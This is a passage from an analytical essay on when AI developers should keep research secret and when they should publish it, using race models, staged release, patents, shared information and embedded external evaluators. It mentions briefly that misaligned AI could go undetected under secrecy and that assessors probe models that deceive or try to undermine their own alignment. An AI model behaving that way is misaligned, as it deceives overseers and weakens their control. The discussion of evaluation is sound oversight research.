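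*T*(*c* − *b*) − *K*

In an invented example, *c* is 5, *b* is 3 and *K* is 1, all in the same arbitrary units. Secrecy gains 2 units a year, so it takes six months to make up for the fixed cost. Combining these numbers with the lead times from the earlier model of rivals and leaks gives the following:

| Situation | Mean lead time | Value of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals working twice as fast, some leaks | 5 months | −0.2 |
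| Four rivals, some leaks | 9 months | 0.5 |
| Two rivals, some leaks | 15 months | 1.5 |
| No rivals, some leaks | 40 months | 5.7 |

A shorter lead makes withholding less worthwhile because there is less time to recover the fixed cost. If *b* is greater than *c*, withholding is never worthwhile, and it becomes worse as the lead grows.

The break-even time is *K*/(*c* − *b*), which is very sensitive to small errors in *c* and *b*. If the harm avoided is really 4 a year and the benefit forgone 3.5, the company needs two years of secrecy to break even instead of six months. Nobody can estimate these quantities so precisely. Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka, for example, could not agree even in hindsight on how much training on human feedback had sped up AI. The formula is more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Two colleagues who both expect a lead of three months may not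 need to settle whether *c* is 4 or 5, since three months is too short either way.

Uncertainty about rivals can also change the answer. In the earlier example, the company thought its four rivals were equally likely to be slow or fast. Its mean lead time is two years if they are slow and just under six months if they are fast. The average is about 15 months, which makes withholding worth 1.5 units. All of that value comes from the chance that the rivals are slow, because the company roughly breaks even if they are fast. Once it has incurred the fixed cost, that cost no longer affects the decision, so it should keep withholding for as long as *c* is greater than *b*.

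Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this calculation. *T* includes the possibility that another research group publishes the same result. They think researchers should ignore that possibility and ask what decision they want the whole field to make. Suppose five groups have the same dangerous method, and each publishes because it expects the others to. The method then spreads immediately, even though all five might have preferred to keep it private. This argument is good when the groups can coordinate, as American physicists did in 1940. It is weaker when they can't, because a group that withholds alone has the drawbacks of secrecy and may delay the method's spread by only a few months.

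### When a rival also keeps quiet

The formula assumes that the harm and the benefit both begin when the secret ends, which is reasonable if a rival publishes the method. But a rival that discovers the method may also keep it secret and use it to build more capable systems, while everyone else's models stay as unsafe as before.

Suppose a rival finds the method after nine months and the public learns about it nine months later. If the rival can do all the harm by itself, secrecy avoids harm for only nine months but gives up the public benefit for eighteen. With the numbers above, withholding is worth

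5 × 0.75 − 3 × 1.5 − 1 = −1.75

instead of 0.5. One rival will often do less harm than a whole industry, though. If it causes harm worth 2 units a year instead of 5, secrecy still avoids 3 units a year during the second nine months, exactly as much as it gives up. The value of withholding then stays at 0.5.

It therefore matters who is likely to rediscover the method. Both developers that were one step short of the twelve-person company's result were large, and a large developer could do much of the harm alone. The company wouldn't know when one of them had rediscovered the method, but it could limit the loss by choosing a publication date at the start and postponing it only if somebody gives a new reason.

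### Races in which everyone can see the score

The harm a rival does with a method depends partly on how the rival reacts to competition. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *x* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

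A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing the race as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

The danger depends on what the teams know about each other. For two teams, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

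| What each team knows | Strong enmity, skill matters a lot (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | Weaker enmity, skill matters less (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. The stronger team wins, so the winner has cut corners only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. This can make public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge, but not when weak winners are common and the teams mind losing less.

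The model covers what teams know about their rivals' progress, but not about their methods. Publishing a method reveals the publisher's progress and also helps other teams catch up. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is the gap between the top two teams divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 1 and publication narrows the gap from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent.

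These are strong assumptions. The first AI decides everything, teams choose their precautions only once, and the team that is ahead always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the last of these. In their model, which concerns two states, a side that leads by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 per cent if it is 6 and 99 per cent if it is 50.

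In the main plotted case, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. At lower values, luck plays a large part, so close rivals gain less by cutting corners. Early research into a new technology is probably like this, because nobody yet knows which approach will work. Once a method is routine and only needs scaling up, a small lead may be worth much more.

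Emery-Xu and colleagues also gave historical examples. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted of producing missiles "like sausages" but didn't prove it. The United States believed it was behind and built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear bombs without starting a race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases aren't an independent test of it. *Information in Risky Technology Races*, a summary of the research, warns against relying too heavily on any single model, including this one.

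*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some experimental evidence. Players who were behind in its idealised race had more reason to choose unsafe development, while those who were ahead chose it less often. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices. This fits poorly with the idea that a team far behind will give up and be careful. It suggests that helping such a team catch up might make it safer, though a game can't show how a company with billions of dollars at stake would behave.

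### Can openness slow a race down?

In two economic models from autumn 2026, developers choose how fast to go, so the models can show when rivals might slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily. If the leading company gets too far ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

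When this risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, racing forever is no longer stable, because each company has too much to lose. In between, either racing or mutual restraint can last. Restraint is harder to sustain if a company's internal progress stays hidden until it releases a product, because the company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is an argument for disclosing what systems can do, which doesn't require explaining how to build them.

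Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a more surprising conclusion about publishing the findings themselves. In Gan's model, three companies develop AI from the point where it can automate programming research to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if they race, and 69 months with a chance of about 4 per cent if they all follow the slower pace that is best for them jointly.

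The companies would choose this slower pace on their own if each published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead by going faster and each would bear the full risk that its own research added. Bostrom expected openness to make a race tighter, but he was considering developers who could still win by privately adding the last step to what everyone knew. In Gan's ideal case, they would have to publish that step too.

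Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this because it comes late, companies hold some findings back, and rivals abroad can use whatever appears. The starting figures of 18 months and 75 per cent come from a scenario, not from measurements. A company that publishes while its rivals don't would get little of the benefit, because the rivals could still pull ahead. The model is therefore a better argument for requiring every developer to publish than for having the twelve-person company publish now.

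### Safer methods, riskier systems

Other developers may also use a published safety method to take more risk. Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled this problem, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains it with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but the systems in use several years later are just as dangerous as before.

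A hypothetical company, for example, accepts a 10 per cent chance of serious failure to get a certain level of performance. The published method would halve that risk if the company changed nothing else. But its rivals have the method too, so it builds a more powerful system, and the risk goes back up to 10 per cent. Drivers sometimes respond to seat belts similarly, by going faster, which usually cancels only part of the benefit. Modeling Cooperation argues that competition between companies can cancel all the benefit of a safer method.

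In the model, companies that already build the most powerful systems they can, regardless of safety, cannot trade a safety improvement for more performance, so it makes them safer. A small improvement may therefore do the most good among the least careful developers. A large enough improvement also helps careful developers, because they eventually reach the same limit on performance.

The model assumes that safety research doesn't raise that limit. This is a serious omission for methods that also improve capabilities, since even the least careful developer could then build something more powerful. A safety method is much less likely to leave total risk higher than before. That requires restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice.

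This kind of response lowers *b* in the decision rule. If it reduces the yearly benefit of publishing from 3 to 1, the break-even lead time falls from six months to three, which strengthens the case for withholding. However, a company that assumes the worst about its rivals when estimating *b* has to assume it in the rest of the analysis too. Rivals reckless enough to waste a safety improvement may also be the developers whose systems most need it.

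### Building advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think openness would make the AI race more dangerous. He explained why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defined AGI as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every intellectual task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it, and expected them to hide AGI for longer while using it to build even more powerful systems.

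Kokotajlo's first argument was about safety. Under such secrecy, only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They would be in a hurry and would have reasons to believe that everything was fine. He thought they would most likely end up with a misaligned AI and not realise it. His second argument was that if they succeeded in aligning the AI, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

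He also came to think secrecy wouldn't slow competitors much, because they were already racing about as hard as they could and foreign governments would find out through spying. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo proposed that companies keep their models' weights secure but publish their best internal test scores and their reasons for believing their systems are safe, and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models under supervision. He estimated that this would put between ten and a thousand times as much brainpower into checking for problems. He was less confident in the particular proposals than in the argument for them.

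One reader replied that power would be concentrated either way, because somebody has to decide what goals the AI will have, and if the developers announced their work, the US government could take control of that decision. The reader also doubted that any existing process could combine the wishes of all humanity into a set of goals. This is a serious objection to the hope that publicity will spread power more widely, but it does little to answer the argument about safety, because more people would still be looking for mistakes, whoever was in charge.

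A stronger reply is Kokotajlo's own former view that even if rivals are working as hard as they can, they may learn from an announcement what to work on. Published test scores would be a much clearer hint than the rumour that preceded OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. Rival companies might not know already, even if foreign intelligence agencies do. If every leading company had to publish its scores, no company would be alone in giving hints, and Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that the companies might find it easier to slow down together.

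The argument only partly applies to a small company with a new training method. Keeping the method secret gives nobody power over a government, so Kokotajlo's second worry hardly applies. His first worry, about too little scrutiny, applies more strongly because twelve people can check less than a few dozen can. The company could get some of the scrutiny that publishing would bring by showing the method to outside assessors instead.

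### What researchers think people should share

An organisation that withholds its work also needs researchers willing to work that way. Bostrom observed that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, partly because papers build their reputations. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked 524 machine-learning researchers how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Eighty-four per cent thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. Respondents also thought researchers should almost always share results and detailed methods, and should be encouraged but not required to share code and training data.

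This roughly matches what researchers already did. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted in 2019 that few researchers or laboratories always published a complete system that others could run. But it fits badly with the aims of a secretive alignment organisation, which may be happy to release a small trained model but wants to hide the idea behind it, the part most researchers think everyone should share.

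Even so, most researchers were open to some caution. Fifty-nine per cent agreed that institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of research before publishing it, and those who gave AI safety a higher priority were more likely to agree. Such a review can still end in publication, so it is easier to support than secrecy.

The survey took place in autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed considerably. Only 17 per cent of those invited responded, and they were more likely than the others to work at universities. All respondents had presented papers at one of two leading conferences, so the survey largely missed people who had chosen to work in secret. It is a better guide to the researchers a secretive organisation would like to recruit, who would probably see a ban on describing their methods as a reason to work elsewhere.

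## Can the use of a technology be controlled without keeping it secret?

An organisation that decides against full secrecy can still try to control when others get a technology, who may use it and what they may do with it. Researchers may accept such limits more readily than secrecy rules like Conjecture's. But rivals can find the same result independently, and investors will still want to see it.

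### Delay and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 in a paper but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters compared with the full model's 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November. The pauses gave OpenAI and its outside partners time to look for misuse and to study how well people and software could recognise machine-written text. In November OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse.

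By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own full-size version. They had used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich and later the head of Conjecture, had announced a replication in June. He planned to release it too, but changed his mind after discussing it with OpenAI and others.

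OpenAI had published the method at the start, so the staged release controlled only the trained weights. Leahy's restraint was voluntary and made little difference once somebody else went ahead. Still, six months was long enough to learn something about misuse before the full model was available to everyone.

Anthropic trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 but delayed selling it and used it for safety research instead. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By waiting, Anthropic avoided starting the rush into chatbots, but it couldn't prevent a rival from starting one.

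Some developers now delay papers as well as models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. The newspaper described this mainly as a way to protect Google's competitive position. In the earlier invented example with four rivals and some leaks, a result has a 52 per cent chance of staying exclusive for six months, so in nearly half of such cases it would stop being exclusive before the delay ended.

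A company can fairly easily delay publication and still give investors access. Investors can learn about the method during the delay, and they know when the company plans to give up its exclusivity. They may press for a later date once they own part of the company, so a company that means to publish should write the date into the investment agreement before taking their money.

### Hosted access

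In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane proposed a general alternative to publishing AI systems. The developer keeps control of the system while letting other people use it. The developer can check who the users are, limit what they ask for, and stop them from altering or copying the software. It can also withdraw access from someone who breaks the rules, which is impossible once that person has downloaded the weights.

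OpenAI publicly announced its Astra model in September 2026 but planned to restrict access to some of its capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly, but Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that only trusted testers would have its strongest cybersecurity capabilities at first. Vetting users helps because a defender checking a program for flaws and a criminal planning to attack it may ask the model the same question.

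Such restrictions weaken as rivals catch up. Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, so anyone may be able to download something comparable to Astra after about half a year. Defenders have to find and repair flaws before then. The restrictions also don't bind a partner with its own copy of the model, and Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032.

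Developers can also offer a training method as a service. Customers send their data, the developer trains a model on its own computers, and customers use the result without seeing how the training worked. Tan's group used such a service from OpenAI to train GPT-4.1 when it studied inoculation prompting, although the new idea in that case came from the group rather than OpenAI.

The hypothetical twelve-person company could use the same arrangement with its investor, who could supply training examples and test the resulting model. This would be much safer than explaining the method, though the investor would still learn that it works. The arrangement would be less useful with the largest developers, because they are unlikely to give a start-up the weights of their best models. To make those models safer with its method, the company would probably have to explain it to the people who train them.

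### Patents and conditional licences

A patent, unlike a trade secret, also binds people who discover the method independently. An owner with ethical concerns can therefore attach conditions to each licence.

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, has controlled some uses of CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, without keeping it secret. The Broad holds patents on using CRISPR in plant and animal cells. In 2016 it licensed the technology to the seed company Monsanto for agriculture, but prohibited three uses. Monsanto could not make gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population much faster than normal inheritance would. It also could not produce sterile seeds that would force farmers to buy new ones every year, or develop tobacco products. In other licences, the Broad has prohibited changes to human embryos and reproductive cells.

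These conditions apply to companies that want to sell products in countries where the Broad Institute has a valid patent. Monsanto had good reason to comply because it needed permission and operated in public. Academic researchers could use CRISPR without paying for a licence, so the conditions did not hold back basic science.

But the Broad was not the only inventor. Jennifer Doudna at the University of California, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues published the basic method first, and the two sides have fought over the US patents for about a decade. In Europe, the Broad lost one of its main patents in 2020 because it had left an original applicant off a later filing. Where both sides hold valid patents, a company may need permission from each, so either can stop it by refusing. A side's ethical conditions have little force where only the other side holds a valid patent.

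In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. The Broad's prohibition did not stop him. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years, but for practising medicine illegally rather than for violating the prohibition.

Patents on AI methods would have the same territorial limit. A US patent does not stop a company from using the patented method to train models in China, and an inventor has to apply in each country where they want protection. Even in the United States, the government can use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can sue only for compensation. A safety organisation therefore couldn't use a US patent to keep its method out of a military system.

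An inventor also often waits two years or more for a patent, and can't get a court to stop anyone from using the method before then. In the hypothetical example with four rivals and some leaks, a secret has a 7 per cent chance of lasting two years. The patent would still bind rivals who had found the method by then, but they might already have used it for more than a year.

An organisation that keeps a method secret risks a rival rediscovering and patenting it, because the United States gives the patent to the first inventor to apply. The rival could then demand payment from the original discoverer. US law protects companies that were already using the method commercially, but only if they began at least a year before the application.

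Enforcement is the weakest part of the plan for AI. It is difficult to detect what a rival does in its own data centre, and American courts don't automatically order a patent infringer to stop. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2006, a patent owner that doesn't make a product has often received only money. That would satisfy most investors, but it wouldn't help an organisation that had obtained the patent in order to prevent dangerous use.

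Developers can also attach conditions to the use of model weights without a patent. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an early version. Meta called the use unauthorised, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

Investors can read a patented method without gaining the right to use it, which solves much of the disclosure paradox. But they may dislike ethical conditions that exclude paying customers, and an investor with enough control could make the company drop those conditions. Founders can reduce this risk by giving the patent to a nonprofit that licenses it to their company. The Broad, also a nonprofit, could impose its conditions without asking Monsanto's shareholders.

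### Selective sharing

Developers can also tell each other about a danger without telling the public. This is one purpose of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. For example, if one developer discovers a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models, it can warn the others before criminals find out.

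The agreement mainly covers problems, which are easier to share than solutions. A company can describe how a safeguard failed without explaining how it trained the model. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025 to look for issues that their own tests might have missed. Neither company had to reveal its training methods to do this.

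Sharing among members can make parallel development less wasteful, since each company doesn't have to discover the same flaw separately. It doesn't restrain developers outside the group. It also adds to what some investors know, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong to the Forum and have invested in other members. The twelve-person company isn't a member and would have to reach its own agreement with each developer.

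Cooperation is harder when the developers are in rival countries. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers whether joint research could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to harm the other. It concludes that shared protocols and verification research might be suitable areas for cooperation. Verification means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, for instance by confirming how much computing power a data centre has used without seeing the model. Both sides need to trust the tools used for this, so they have an obvious reason to build them together.

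The twelve-person company's method is a bad candidate by these criteria, because it would also let a rival's models learn to program from fewer examples. The company might safely share part of its work, such as a procedure for measuring how often a model states falsehoods. Other developers could then check their own systems and would know how large an improvement was possible. Knowing the size of the improvement would give rivals a hint, so the company would have to judge how close they already were to finding the method.

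### Evidence without the recipe

An organisation that keeps its method private may still want people to believe that the method works. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety claims should meet a stricter standard of evidence when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. For example, a company that claims its method makes a small chatbot produce fewer false statements might only need to publish its test results. If it claimed that the same method made an AI system safe to run a biology laboratory unsupervised, outsiders would need to test the system by trying hard to make it fail.

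Navaie's proposed code of practice includes four levels of disclosure, intended to reconcile openness with infohazards and commercial secrets, and a procedure for ruling on suspected infohazards. The code is meant to let other people inspect and challenge the evidence, not to certify that any system is safe.

Navaie also checked ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found that nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result. The sample is small, so the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. The test is also hard for new work to pass, since researchers can rarely cite a replication of a result they are only now publishing. Even so, if independent checks are rare in a field, researchers have little basis for accepting claims about methods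 they can't see.

Outside assessors can check such claims. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious people, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's staff can examine this information and tell the public what they conclude.

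*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

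METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is far better than leaving gaps unexplained. However, much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on the points where other experts might have disagreed.

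In November, OpenAI began a similar programme with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, in principles it had published earlier, also wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public.

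*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, details the terms of a six-week project to study the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce accepts no payment. Its complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will have findings that the public can't see.

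Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will look for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors. The published terms differ mainly in how much the assessors see and what they can disclose about the limits on their work:

| Assessor | Access | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the assessor can disclose about the limits |
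|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, similar to employees | Non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, a handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |
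| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information | The conditions and limitations of its work |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. Daniel Kokotajlo worried about companies using powerful AI in secret before announcing it, and Transluce could tell the board's committee about such a model but not the public. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Sam Altman had said he would grant "employee level" access, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable.

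Assessors can also have commercial interests. Goodfire, for instance, develops its own training methods and could benefit from learning where OpenAI's methods fall short. An investor who also backs a competitor has a similar conflict. OpenAI's own protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has set standards for what such evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them.

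Parallel development does little to undermine this arrangement. If a rival discovers the same method, the assessors' evidence about how well it works is still as useful, and perhaps more useful because more people will be using the method. The assessors' report can also help a company raise money without explaining its method to investors. But assessors can't stop the method from spreading, and a favourable report might encourage rivals to look for it.

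### The cryptography findings of 2026

During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, working independently with unreleased models, discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them. Engineers have to replace the affected methods with post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. The two companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

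The companies promptly told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to make it harder for users to get help with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

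Anthropic had published other results of this kind. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published results on the mathematics behind some post-quantum methods, but an attack based on them would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists. Anthropic seems to have based its disclosure decisions on whether a result endangered systems that people currently rely on, which is a sensible form of tiered disclosure.

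Two companies had already made discoveries of this kind independently, and a third was making progress. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google, to a lesser extent, had also told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies and the government kept this quiet for months, but then had to reveal part of it because organisations won't hurry to replace their cryptography without being told why. Every other capable laboratory also learned from the warning that there was something to find.

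Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that the National Security Agency went further and asked both companies to stop this research and keep any further work within a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The joint statement doesn't mention such a request. Barrett (2026) reported on 8 December, in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, that the agency disputed these accounts.

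Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, opposes slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time to respond, but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or "a handful of AI laboratories" (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried to break it and failed, so they need researchers to keep trying. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cite her argument, have their own reasons to oppose a pause.

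The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support her view. If two companies could find such weaknesses within months, others with similar models probably can too. A pause would then leave defenders less certain about which systems to replace first, while a foreign laboratory continued its work.

Her argument is less convincing about theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Each step towards a practical attack gives thieves more to steal, even if the company never intends to publish its work. A pause would help if foreign laboratories were years behind and good at spying, but much less if they were a few months behind. Outsiders can't tell which is true, partly because the companies are withholding the dates of their discoveries.

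How long the secret needs to last depends on who has to replace their cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, within about seven months of their statement. At the rates in the invented example with four rivals and some leaks, a secret has a 47 per cent chance of lasting seven months but only a 2 per cent chance of lasting three years. Hospitals, banks and small companies with old equipment may well need three years, so the two companies' silence protects them much less than it protects the companies.
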